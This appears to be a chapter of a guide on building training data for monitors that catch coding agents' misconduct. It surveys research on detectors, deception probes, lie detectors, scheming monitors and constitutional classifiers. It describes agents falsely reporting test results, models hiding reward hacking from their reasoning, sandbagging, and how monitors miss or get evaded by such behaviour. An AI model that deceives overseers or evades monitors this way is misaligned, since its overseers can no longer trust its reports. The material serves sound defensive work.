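After choosing its models, the coding team must decide how to run them. Customers will give the same model different instructions and use it for jobs that take five minutes or five hours, and some will fine-tune it. These changes are easier to prepare for than another developer's next release, because the team already has the model and can run it under almost any settings.

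### How sampling settings change the words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule uses these probabilities to pick one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) defines the common alternatives. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

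$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a coding agent has written "All tests" and the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.6, "pass" 0.3 and "succeeded" 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so "succeeded" appears about nine times as often as at 0.5.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. With $p = 0.8$, the agent could write "passed" or "pass" but never "succeeded". Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Both remove the rare words that human writers occasionally choose.

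A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, so the text has a wider vocabulary and fewer repeated phrases. Commercial services tend to offer two variants: a frequency penalty, which grows each time a token recurs, and a presence penalty, which doesn't. These penalties are probably a bad idea for coding agents, which have to repeat file and variable names exactly.

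### What detectors of AI text do under other settings

The best-known test of these settings is *RAID* (2024), in which Dugan, Hwang and colleagues had eleven models write eight kinds of text, using greedy decoding and plain random sampling. They repeated both with a repetition penalty of 1.2 on the models that allowed it. They then ran twelve existing detectors, without training them on this data, at thresholds meant to flag 5% of human texts.

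The repetition penalty reduced the share of AI text that detectors caught by as much as 38 points. Detectors also did better on greedy text than on sampled text, with or without the penalty. In one of the worst cases, Binoculars caught all of the news articles that GPT-4 wrote with greedy decoding, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with sampling and a penalty. The change of model can't explain the whole drop, because Binoculars caught 62% of the Mistral base model's text when Dugan and colleagues averaged over every setting and kind of text.

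Results for newer detectors match those for older ones on greedy decoding but not on the repetition penalty. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports recall at a 1% false positive rate for eight versions of a detector. All eight caught more greedy text than sampled text, by 3 to 7 points, and more text written with a repetition penalty than without one, by 2 to 7 points.

Training data may explain the reversal. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a contest based on RAID, drew its training and test documents from the same distribution, with the same models and decoding rules. A detector trained on such data has examples of penalized text to learn from, which the detectors in the original test may have lacked. If that is the reason, including a setting in training can make text that detectors handled badly no harder than other text. The reversal could also reflect differences between models, because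 only open models in RAID offered the penalty. Comparing texts with and without it therefore partly compares different sets of models.

The effect of a setting depends on what the detector measures. One simple detector scores a text by the probability another language model assigns to it. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), this detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on news text from a small model, OPT-2.7B, at a temperature of 0.7, but only 0.79 with a top-p of 0.96 and 0.68 with a top-k of 40. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most probable words more often, and this detector treats high probability as a sign of AI text. The strongest of the older detectors in the same comparison varied less, from 0.87 to 0.97.

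*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) has similar results for a trained classifier. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.99 on text from beam search, which keeps several partial texts going and returns the most probable one. It fell to 0.96 for a top-p of 0.8 and 0.93 for a top-k of 10. The standard detectors in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) did noticeably worse on scientific text by OpenAI's GPT-5 as the frequency penalty rose. Two new detectors that also use the shape of a model's probability distribution stayed fairly stable.

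*Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) found that the generating model affected the distribution of texts most. The frequency penalty also had a large effect, while changing top-p had only a limited one. This supports spending most of the budget on different models and only a little on different sampling settings.

A monitor that checks reports against the command log should also be less sensitive to sampling than these detectors are. A monitor that has learned a model's usual phrases for covering up a failure may miss cover-ups at a higher temperature, because those phrases will be less common. Unlikely tokens can also change what an agent does, for example by leading it to run the wrong command, so the share of sessions that end in failure may change.

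### Instructions that the training data lacks

Operators rewrite system prompts far more often than they adjust sampling settings. The study by Xia and colleagues that compared seven models and four kinds of text also used six different prompts to request each text. One prompt gave only basic information such as a title and a length, another included three human-written examples, and a third asked the model to imitate one example's style. Two more asked for step-by-step thinking. The last had the model criticize its own draft and revise it up to three times to make it sound more human.

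The researchers trained a separate detector on the output of each of six prompts and tested each detector on all six, keeping the model and the kind of text the same. Accuracy was nearly perfect under familiar conditions and substantially lower under unfamiliar ones. This result covers changes of model and subject as well as prompt. Obvious giveaways can't explain the losses, because the researchers removed openings like "Certainly!", section titles, bullet points and other formatting before training. The prompts also asked for texts about as long as the human ones.

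No single feature of the writing explained which detectors transferred. In some combinations of model and text type, accuracy on other prompts correlated above 0.7 with a shift in one feature, such as use of the passive voice or the share of short sentences, but the feature varied between combinations. So a team can't standardize one feature, such as sentence length, and expect its monitor to handle every new prompt.

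Prompts also matter when builders use them to produce training data. A common way to build a deception probe is to instruct a model to be honest in one set of conversations and deceptive in another, then train the probe to tell the resulting activations apart. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All* found that the choice of instructions explained 70% of the probe's performance, far more than any other factor. Instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved accuracy by 20% on average across ten scenarios. A closely related paper, *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), concludes that organizations should build specialized probes for the deception they are worried about instead of looking for a universal one.

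### Training in several styles

The best evidence that varied settings help a misconduct monitor concerns writing style. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes to separate honest from deceptive answers by Google's Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters). Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on answers in the same neutral style as the training data.

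Kumar then changed the style in eight ways, including pirate talk, slang, formal academic prose and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing. Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The averages rose to 0.979 and 0.983. The activations already contained the information the probes needed, but the probes trained on the narrower data had relied on something that disappeared when the style changed.

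Adding four styles takes very little work for a gain of that size. The experiment covered only two sizes of one model family, though. A more serious problem is that Kumar's deceptive answers came from a system prompt that told the model to give false ones, and the model didn't always obey. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labeled deceptive were correct. The probes still separated the two classes almost perfectly, so they were probably detecting the instruction to deceive more than deception. A coding agent that misreports its tests usually has no such instruction, and style-varied training wouldn't help a probe that relies on one.

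Another way to reduce the influence of style is to restrict what a probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* breaks activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A language model then compares the examples that score highest and lowest on each component and judges whether the difference looks like deception in general. On reports about insider trading, a probe that used only the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one with ideally chosen components. It closed only 25% on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The components that an ordinary probe weighted heavily mostly seemed to reflect surface features of its training data. This method needs no new transcripts, so a team could try it alongside style-varied data, but the sandbagging result is a reason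 not to rely on it alone.

### Short training examples and long sessions

Length causes a more mechanical problem, which Kramár and colleagues studied in their probes for Gemini. These probes check only what users send to the model, not its answers or actions, for requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, with attack requests under 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens.

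Each long attack consisted of a harmful request placed before, after or among whole code repositories. An attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. A probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of the long attacks.

The arithmetic of averaging explains most of this. An attention probe gives each token $j$ a score $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$, both learned, and calculates the weighted average

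$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j}$$

(The probes in the paper add up several of these averages.) Suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long, and the probe gives each token in it 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request has about 98% of the total weight. With 900,000 ordinary tokens around it, it has about 5%, so the score is close to what the harmless code alone would get. A plain average would give the request less than 0.01% of the weight in the longer prompt.

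After training on long prompts, the attention probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. But the activations for million-token prompts did not fit in the memory of Google's training chips, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive as training on short prompts.

A different design came close using short prompts alone. It calculates the weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

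$$\text{score} = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

No amount of code around a harmful request can dilute the windows inside that request. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. A design that Google found by automated search missed 4.8% and flagged 1.7%.

Taking a maximum risks more false alarms on long prompts, because a 900,000-token prompt contains nearly 900,000 windows and any of them could trigger one. Some probes that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% or 82% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens seems to limit this, but a false positive rate of 1.2% is still 60 times the 0.02% that a busy service might need.

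The new design mostly solved the problem of length, but other problems remained. The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% and 36%, respectively. Training on long examples helps with long inputs, but it doesn't replace training on examples in other formats.

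In these artificial prompts, one short passage contained the whole offense, but in a coding session a false report may be a single sentence at the end, 100,000 tokens after the failed test that contradicts it. A monitor using the ten-token window might still detect the contradiction, because the model's activations for the final sentence can carry information from the earlier log. The team would have to test on agents' output whether they carry enough. If the session is longer than a text classifier's input limit, someone has to decide what to cut, and the failed test could be in the part removed.

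### When someone fine-tunes the model

There is less evidence on fine-tuning. Duan found that probes, which read a model's activations, often lose accuracy after the model is fine-tuned, and text classifiers have a similar problem. RAID includes three base models and their developers' chat versions, so it shows how fine-tuning a model affects a detector.

Chat fine-tuning usually made a model's text easier to detect. Across three pairs of base and chat models and twelve detectors, recall was higher on the chat version in 33 of 36 comparisons. Some of the differences were very large. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 29% of the Mistral base model's text and 96% of the chat version's. All three exceptions involved MPT models. For example, one detector trained on GPT-2's text caught 53% of the MPT base version's output and 42% of the chat version's.

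This is probably partly because the chat versions wrote more predictable text. Dugan and colleagues found that human writing had an average perplexity of 9.1, while Mistral's text fell from 7.7 before chat fine-tuning to 4.3 after it. A customer who fine-tuned the same model on human-written emails might well raise its perplexity back toward the human level. The prompts also differed, since the chat models received a direct request and the base models received the opening of a document to continue, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

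A change in training that removes a sign of misbehavior without removing the misbehavior is more worrying for misconduct monitors. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes such a case in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analyzed an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

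Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less.

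A monitor that catches a shortcut only when the reasoning mentions it could have had a recall of at most 88.8% at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. Someone who tracked only how often hacking-related words appeared would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Developers can also train on a model's reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes one such error. During training that affected Claude Mythos and two other models, Anthropic exposed about 8% of the models' written reasoning to the system that scored them. Redwood says this significantly reduces its confidence that the reasoning reveals any intent to misbehave. A team that buys access to a model may not know about such accidents, so its monitor should not depend on an agent's admissions.

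A policy trained against a monitor is not a random sample of the policies the monitor might be used on. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the detector used in training still missed some deceptive answers.

### A grid of settings for the coding team

The team already plans to collect 17,000 training transcripts from ten models. It can vary the settings across these transcripts without collecting more, so only the longer sessions add to the cost.

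| What varies | In the training data | Only in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The developer's default in 80% of sessions; another temperature in 20%, where the service allows it | A top-p value absent from training |
| System prompt | 20 prompts, some of which tell the agent to report failures | 5 other prompts |
| Style of the final report | The model's own style in half of sessions; brief, chatty or heavily formatted in the rest | Formal prose and tables |
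| Session length | The mix in customers' real sessions, up to 200,000 tokens | Longer sessions |
| Written reasoning | Left in half of the transcripts and removed from the other half | Each test session with and without it |
| Fine-tuning | 10 customers' versions of one open model, 100 sessions each | 5 other customers' versions |

The 1,000 fine-tuned sessions would replace half of the 2,000 planned for that open model. The exact shares are guesses. Sampling settings get a small share because their effects are probably small for this monitor, and report styles get a larger one because Kumar's four extra styles made a big difference. Removing the reasoning requires no new sessions.

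The team should draw each setting at random and independently for every session, rather than try to fill every combination. Two sampling options, 20 prompts, four styles, three ranges of length and two ways of handling the reasoning make 960 combinations, or about two sessions for each if a model supplies 2,000. With random draws, about half of a model's transcripts will include reasoning, and both halves will have roughly the same mix of everything else, so the team can compare them.

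Choosing settings at random still leaves the monitor a shortcut if some settings produce more misconduct than others. Suppose agents make false reports in 1% of sessions when the system prompt tells them to admit failures, and in 9% when it doesn't. A monitor that reads the system prompt can improve its training score just by checking for that instruction. The team can hide the system prompt from the monitor, since the log and the report are enough to decide whether a claim about tests is false. If the monitor needs the system prompt for something else, the team can choose training sessions so that false reports are equally common with and without the instruction.

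Testing each unfamiliar setting separately would take too much data, because measuring recall to within about 10 points takes 2,000 sessions if one session in 20 contains a false report. The team could instead set aside 100 sessions from each of the ten training models and use unfamiliar settings for everything at once except fine-tuning, which it can test on the five customers' versions. Those sessions would provide about 50 false reports and a margin of error of up to 14 points. If recall is close to its level under the familiar settings, the team can keep the grid as it is. If recall is 30 points lower, the team should collect more sessions that change only one setting, starting with system prompts, because customers will change those most often.

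## Where to get examples of misbehavior

The coding team's 17,000 training sessions may already contain enough examples of misconduct. If agents misreport test results in 5% of them, the team has 850 examples. Builders who worry about rarer behavior, such as an agent disabling its own oversight, may have no real examples at all. One reason, according to *Testing few shot coup probes*, is that a developer with many natural examples of an AI thinking about escape would probably stop using that AI.

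Monitor builders therefore create examples of misbehavior on purpose. The table lists four ways to get a false test report and, for each, a misleading cue it could introduce into the training data.

| Method | How it produces a false test report | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | The agent faces tests that can't all pass and a user who insists on success | The pressure itself, such as a threat or a deadline |
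| Instruction | The prompt tells the agent to claim success whatever happens | The instruction, or remarks by the agent that reveal it |
| Another author | A person or another model rewrites the agent's honest report as a false one | A change of style between the session and the report |
| Written rules | A model invents the whole session, log included, from a description of the misconduct | Stock phrases and unnaturally tidy logs |

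Rewritten reports cause an extra problem for probes. According to *Testing few shot coup probes*, a model's activations are probably different when a developer forces malicious text on it than when it produces such text unprompted.

Using invented sessions is riskiest when all the bad examples are invented and the harmless ones come from real customers. Text from language models has a distinctive vocabulary and structure, and *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on it may learn to use these features.

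A team can weaken all of these cues by getting harmless examples the same way it gets examples of misbehavior. For example, it can keep the sessions in which an agent under the same pressure admitted that the tests failed.

### Lies drawn out by pressure

One clear advantage of pressure is that the lie is the model's own response in its own words. Researchers had mostly tested earlier lie detectors on synthetic lies or on models taught to deceive, with poor results, and one suspected cause was off-policy training data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tried on-policy lies instead. They collected about 200,000 labeled honest and dishonest examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

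A statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so the researchers had to establish what each model believed. They asked each model a question in a neutral context, then asked it again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged the candidates, given the correct answers and other background information.

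In one setting, the system prompt told the model that it was a chess program and would be permanently shut down if its rating rose too high. The model chose a worse move and stood by it when asked to reconsider. In another, earlier examples taught the model that a star marked the right answer. The model then picked a starred wrong answer and justified it with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star. Other settings cast the model as a company's spokesperson or had a user state a mistaken opinion.

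Models told many lies under pressure, but the rate depended heavily on the setting. Every model lied more than 76% of the time in the settings where models hid their abilities, while the rate stayed below about 32% in the settings that tested whether a model would agree with a mistaken user.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer, with a single letter, whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and truths. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, and more training did not close the gap.

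That was barely better than not training at all. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had scored between 0.46 and 0.80 with only a prompt, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. A team that can afford to run a large model on every transcript may therefore not need a trained lie detector. If it can't, it could still use the large model to label training data.

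Transfer depended on how similar the lies looked. Detectors trained on one kind of claimed inability worked on another, but detectors trained on other lies almost never caught models hiding their abilities. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Combining more types of lie didn't improve transfer either, whereas in MOOD variety helped with some unseen kinds of misconduct.

The examples that Hopkins and colleagues published suggest how a detector could succeed without recognizing lies. In the chess example, the dishonest transcript has a system prompt that threatens shutdown, while the honest one just says the program plays well. In the reasoning example, only the dishonest transcript contains a star. A detector that reads the whole transcript could learn to look for threats and stars, which wouldn't help it detect a lie about a product recall.

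### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answers. In the star example, the process that wrote the justification may have had no information about the star's influence. If so, the model produced a plausible reason without concealing anything, and training could not teach it to report a cause it can't detect. Consistent with this, models were better at judging whether another AI had lied than whether they had lied themselves. This explanation is less of a worry for the coding team, because their monitor reads another model's transcript.

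Another explanation is that some of the lies were unplanned. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it because the question was worded differently. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognize agreement with a user, which has little in common with planned deception.

Finally, the context may change what the model believes. A model may hold different beliefs while it plays a spokesperson. Its answer would then contradict its earlier one without being a lie, and the detector would learn to recognize a change of context rather than lying.

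The last two explanations are partly about how the training data was labeled. The label "lie" may have covered several different things, and if so, even a perfect learner would have found no feature common to all of them.

### When the labels are wrong

Some labels in the lie-detector study were unreliable because they came from simple signals, such as whether a model's answer moved toward the user's opinion. A model's answers also vary at random, and this rule counted every random move toward the user as flattery. A review by GPT-5 changed about 25% of the study's labels. It changed 46% of the labels for whether a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message itself.

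GPT-5's labels are uncertain too. One human annotator checked about ten examples of most types and agreed with the labels on all ten cases of flattery, eight of ten factual lies, seven of ten cases of unfaithful reasoning and six of ten lies in games. These samples are tiny, but Hopkins and colleagues also say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

Random labeling errors limit how well any detector can score. Suppose 10% of the labels in each half of a balanced test set are wrong, and a monitor ranks every truly bad transcript above every truly harmless one. Both labels are right in 81% of the pairs that AUROC compares, and the monitor wins all of those. In 18% of pairs one label is wrong, so the two transcripts are really of the same kind and the monitor wins half the time. In the last 1% both are wrong and it always loses. Its measured score is

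$$0.81 \times 1 + 0.18 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.90$$

The fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on familiar lies. Either few of the labels were wrong, or the wrong labels followed a pattern that the detectors learned, such as labeling every agreement with the user as a lie. Patterned mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because they raise the score on familiar data while making the detector worse.

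Labeling is easier for the coding team because they can usually check the command log to see whether the tests passed, so they don't need to establish what the agent believed.

### Lies told on instruction

Some of the best published results on deception come from much simpler training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using two datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained answers to simple roleplaying scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic deception, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests, and AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

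These results conflict with the lie-detector study less than they seem to. The probes read a larger model's activations, while Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models to give a verdict and acknowledge that methods based on internal representations may do better. The 1% false positive rate is also for chat unrelated to deception. An honest answer about a suspicious trade is much more likely to set off a deception probe than a recipe is, so the rate on relevant honest answers could be well above 1%.

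A probe's false alarm rate can depend heavily on its training data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by the research organization FAR.AI, used DolusChat, a dataset in which an assistant has a reason to hide some fact from the user, to test probes trained on different datasets. With thresholds set to catch 90% of deceptive answers, a probe trained on DolusChat itself flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers. A probe trained on MASK, a set of questions that pressure a model to lie, flagged 3.7%, and one trained on simple true and false statements flagged 14%. On a Qwen model, probes trained on MASK flagged at least 43% of honest answers.

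Another weakness of instructed deception is that probes may detect the instruction to deceive more than the deception itself, as those in Kumar's experiments appeared to do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider their own probes promising but not yet a robust defense.

The misconduct used to test a monitor can contain similar clues. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf and colleagues found that monitors sometimes detected an agent's assigned secret task from comments or names in the code that mentioned making something "subtle". An agent told to hide something might well write this, but one that misbehaves without instructions may not, so the test may overstate how much real misconduct these monitors would catch.

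The labels were unusually reliable because a program checked whether the agent had completed its secret, harmful task. The researchers discarded the runs in which it hadn't, about 49% of those with such a task. This avoided doubtful labels but left the test with no agents that tried the task and failed, which an operator would presumably also want to catch.

### The model's own words or someone else's

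FAR.AI also ran the most direct comparison of on-policy and off-policy data. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a linear probe selects which answers an expensive reviewer checks during a model's training. The off-policy answers came from people or from other companies' models. For the on-policy answers, the researchers asked the model in training to write one truthful and one deceptive answer to each prompt, and had another model verify them. About 90% of the prompts produced a usable pair. The model wrote these lies on request, so they were on-policy only in their wording.

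The researchers then trained and tested probes on each kind of text, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Probe trained on | Tested on text by other authors | Tested on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Text by other authors | Fewest false alarms at both sizes | Most false alarms: at high recall, more than half of the 8B model's honest answers |
| The model's own text | More false alarms, and at 70B nearly as many as in the worst case | Few false alarms at 70B, close to the best result up to 90% recall |

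A monitor runs on what the model itself writes, so the right-hand column is the relevant one, and there the on-policy probe did much better. The best result overall came from using off-policy text for both training and testing, but those answers were shorter and followed instructions better, which probably made them easier to classify.

Until the new model is released, the coding team can't collect on-policy data and has only transcripts from other models, the condition with the worst results in the table. Its monitor may suffer less than these probes did, especially if it reads text instead of activations. The risk is still a good reason to reserve money for the 1,000 transcripts the team plans to collect from the new model. Because the experiment held recall fixed, the probes' decline appeared as more false alarms. A monitor with a fixed threshold could instead start to miss misconduct.

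Another experiment from 2026 seems to favor off-policy data. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit wrong answers. Each training conversation contained an answer to a factual question, and then the user asked whether the model had lied. The off-policy and on-policy versions used the same questions. The wrong answers in the off-policy version were multiple-choice options that GPT-4.1 had never picked in ten attempts, while those in the on-policy version were mistakes it had made.

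Off-policy training produced honesty that transferred further. In one test, the system prompt told the model to argue for an answer and hide any mistake. The off-policy model confessed 48 percentage points more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right, compared with 5 points for the on-policy model. The gap between the two models was even larger when they acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as getting the user's email address, and then had to say whether they had a hidden goal.

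But this training also made the model less accurate. On new questions that GPT-4.1 normally answered correctly, the off-policy model was wrong 48% of the time and the on-policy model 11%. (The post gives the original model's error rate on these questions as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another.) Half of the training conversations began with a wrong answer, so the model also learned to give wrong answers.

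Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain the difference in transfer. They suspected that a model believes its own mistakes and so can't learn much from confessing them, but training on mistakes the model made often worked no better or worse than training on mistakes it made rarely. The experiment used one model and mostly one training run per version, so the result itself may not replicate.

More importantly for a monitoring team, this method trains a model to confess, not a separate monitor. A confessing model may use information about its own beliefs that a monitor reading the transcript lacks. The loss of accuracy also wouldn't matter much in a monitor, because nobody asks a monitor factual questions. So the finding doesn't outweigh FAR.AI's, which comes from an actual detector, but it does show that the most natural-looking training data isn't always the best.

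### Invented conversations and sessions

Synthetic data has worked well when its creators took care to remove cues that gave away the labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted probes that recognize conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, the examples relied too much on particular words.

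They then split the work into steps. GPT-4o first invented a wide range of situations, then wrote messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. It also rated how high the stakes were from 1 to 10 and how confident it was in that rating. The researchers discarded examples with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. Finally, they trained a simple classifier that only counts words and removed the examples in which a few words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the stakes. This last check is simple enough for any team with synthetic data to run.

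The probes were tested on six existing datasets, most of them real text such as medical records and conversations about mental health. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91, according to the abstract of a workshop talk on the study. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model in the comparison caught 55%.

The AUROC may also somewhat overstate the probes' performance. GPT-4o labeled the test data by the same procedure as the training data, and the researchers again discarded the ambiguous cases. The test therefore left out the borderline conversations that a real service receives, and any quirks in how GPT-4o labels high stakes would have raised the probes' scores. However, the researchers labeled some of the examples by hand, and their labels mostly matched GPT-4o's.

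McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 real, labeled examples from the kind of conversation used in the test improved the probes a lot. Synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available, so they make a good case for combining the two.

Detecting high stakes mostly means recognizing a subject, so it might be easier to learn from invented text than detecting misconduct is. Storf and colleagues worked on detecting misconduct, using 2,000 synthetic agent sessions, half of which contained scheming. In one pipeline, STRIDE, a model writes a whole session at once and revises it until another model finds it realistic. In the other, Gloom, one model plays the agent and another plays the computer it works on.

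The researchers checked the labels with a model and gave it the misconduct each session was supposed to contain. Without that information, the model would have thrown out sessions whose misconduct it failed to detect. Those sessions are the most important ones for training a monitor, and the remaining data would have made the monitor look better than it was.

Storf and colleagues used this data mainly to choose prompts. They tried 15 prompts on each of three language models and kept the best combinations, which they then tested on 7,500 sessions in which agents ran real code in five environments. They scored the monitors by AUROC restricted to false positive rates up to 20%, where guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitor chosen on Gloom's sessions scored 0.853, and the one chosen on STRIDE's scored 0.866.

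Further tuning rarely helped and sometimes did harm. The researchers revised the best prompts by hand and with automatic optimizers, but the revised prompts increasingly relied on quirks of the synthetic sessions. Only revision by hand on STRIDE's data improved results significantly. In a separate trial with an open model, Kimi K2.6, choosing the best of the 15 prompts raised the score by 0.19, and fine-tuning on the synthetic sessions did not significantly improve on that.

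The synthetic data does not seem to be the cause of this ceiling. When Storf and colleagues chose and revised a prompt using 1,000 sessions from the test environments, the monitor scored 0.81, no better than with prompts chosen on synthetic sessions. This was a limited trial, and realistic data may be more valuable for training a classifier than for choosing a prompt. Still, a team that only needs to choose a prompt can probably do it with synthetic sessions, as long as it stops early.

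### Rules for both sides of the line

Anthropic uses the most developed version of this approach to stop people from getting help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) begins with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, blocked requests include help acquiring restricted chemicals, while allowed requests include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications.

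A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests then writes questions for every category in the list, with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers expand the data by translating and paraphrasing it, changing the system prompt, and adding disguises that people use to get around safeguards. They also mix in ordinary harmless conversations from contractors. When the list changes, they can generate new data and retrain.

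The harmless rules were essential. An early prototype, built to be as strict as possible, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. For a later version, the researchers greatly expanded the harmless rules, among other changes, and the new classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. With the classifiers, the system blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts unlike those in training, compared with 14% without them.

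Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of the harmless rules by training classifiers without the examples those rules had generated, while keeping the ordinary harmless conversations. Including the examples improved robustness by more than 40%. Harmless data helps to catch harmful requests because it allows a lower threshold for flagging them. A classifier that gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions needs a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and a high threshold lets more dangerous requests through.

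They then removed one group of harmless examples at a time: innocent chemistry, innocent questions about other subjects, or harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. Removing any group reduced performance, especially for the classifier that read the model's answers. The last group counts as harmless here because the classifier is only supposed to detect chemical weapons, and including it should help prevent the overflowing that Martin and Roger described. Using more training data and more kinds of rewording also generally improved recall at a fixed FPR.

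More data did not help when its labels were doubtful. The researchers generated adversarial examples automatically, but some of the "benign" ones were so close to the harmful categories that they made the training data noisier, so the researchers left that data out when training the improved classifiers.

The classifiers still struggled with difficult science, flagging 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test but 26% of those in a much harder test written by experts. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited ability, since larger ones did better. The training data may also have had too few examples of harmless expert work, because many of the rules for harmless content concern household products and school chemistry.

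*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier, also writes rules for both sides before generating any data. Its rules protect legitimate uses of a dangerous subject, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that kept the earlier system's method of making training data but changed what the classifiers read. In the earlier system, one classifier read the user's message and another read only the model's answer, but some answers look harmless without the question. The new system used a single classifier that read both together. Paid testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. That is about half the rate, though the counts are too small to be sure how large the improvement is.

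The final version begins with a low-compute probe, which passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. The probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the training data. Replacing the synthetic pipeline's labels with scores from an existing classifier made little difference. Most of the progress in 2026 therefore seems to have come from giving the classifiers more context and combining them better, and some from newer underlying models.

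Inventing examples from written rules probably works better for weapons than it would for lies. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever wrote them, so an invented example is also a real one. Whether a sentence is a lie depends on facts outside it, and often on what the speaker believes. An invented coding session falls in between. Its log can show that a report is false, but a log written by a language model may be much cleaner than one from a real computer.

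### Bad examples for the coding team

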